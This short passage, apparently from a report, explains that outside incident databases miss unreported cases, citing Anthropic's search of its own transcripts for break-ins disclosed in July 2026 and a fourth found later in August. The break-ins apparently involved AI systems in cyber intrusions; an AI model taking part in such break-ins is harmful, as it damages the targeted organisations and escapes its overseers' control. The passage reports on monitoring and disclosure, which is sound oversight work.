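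Outside databases lack incidents that nobody reports, and even a company searching its own records can overlook some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like those it disclosed in July 2026 and found three. In August it found a fourth, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The people who maintain outside databases could not have run these searches, because only Anthropic had the transcripts.
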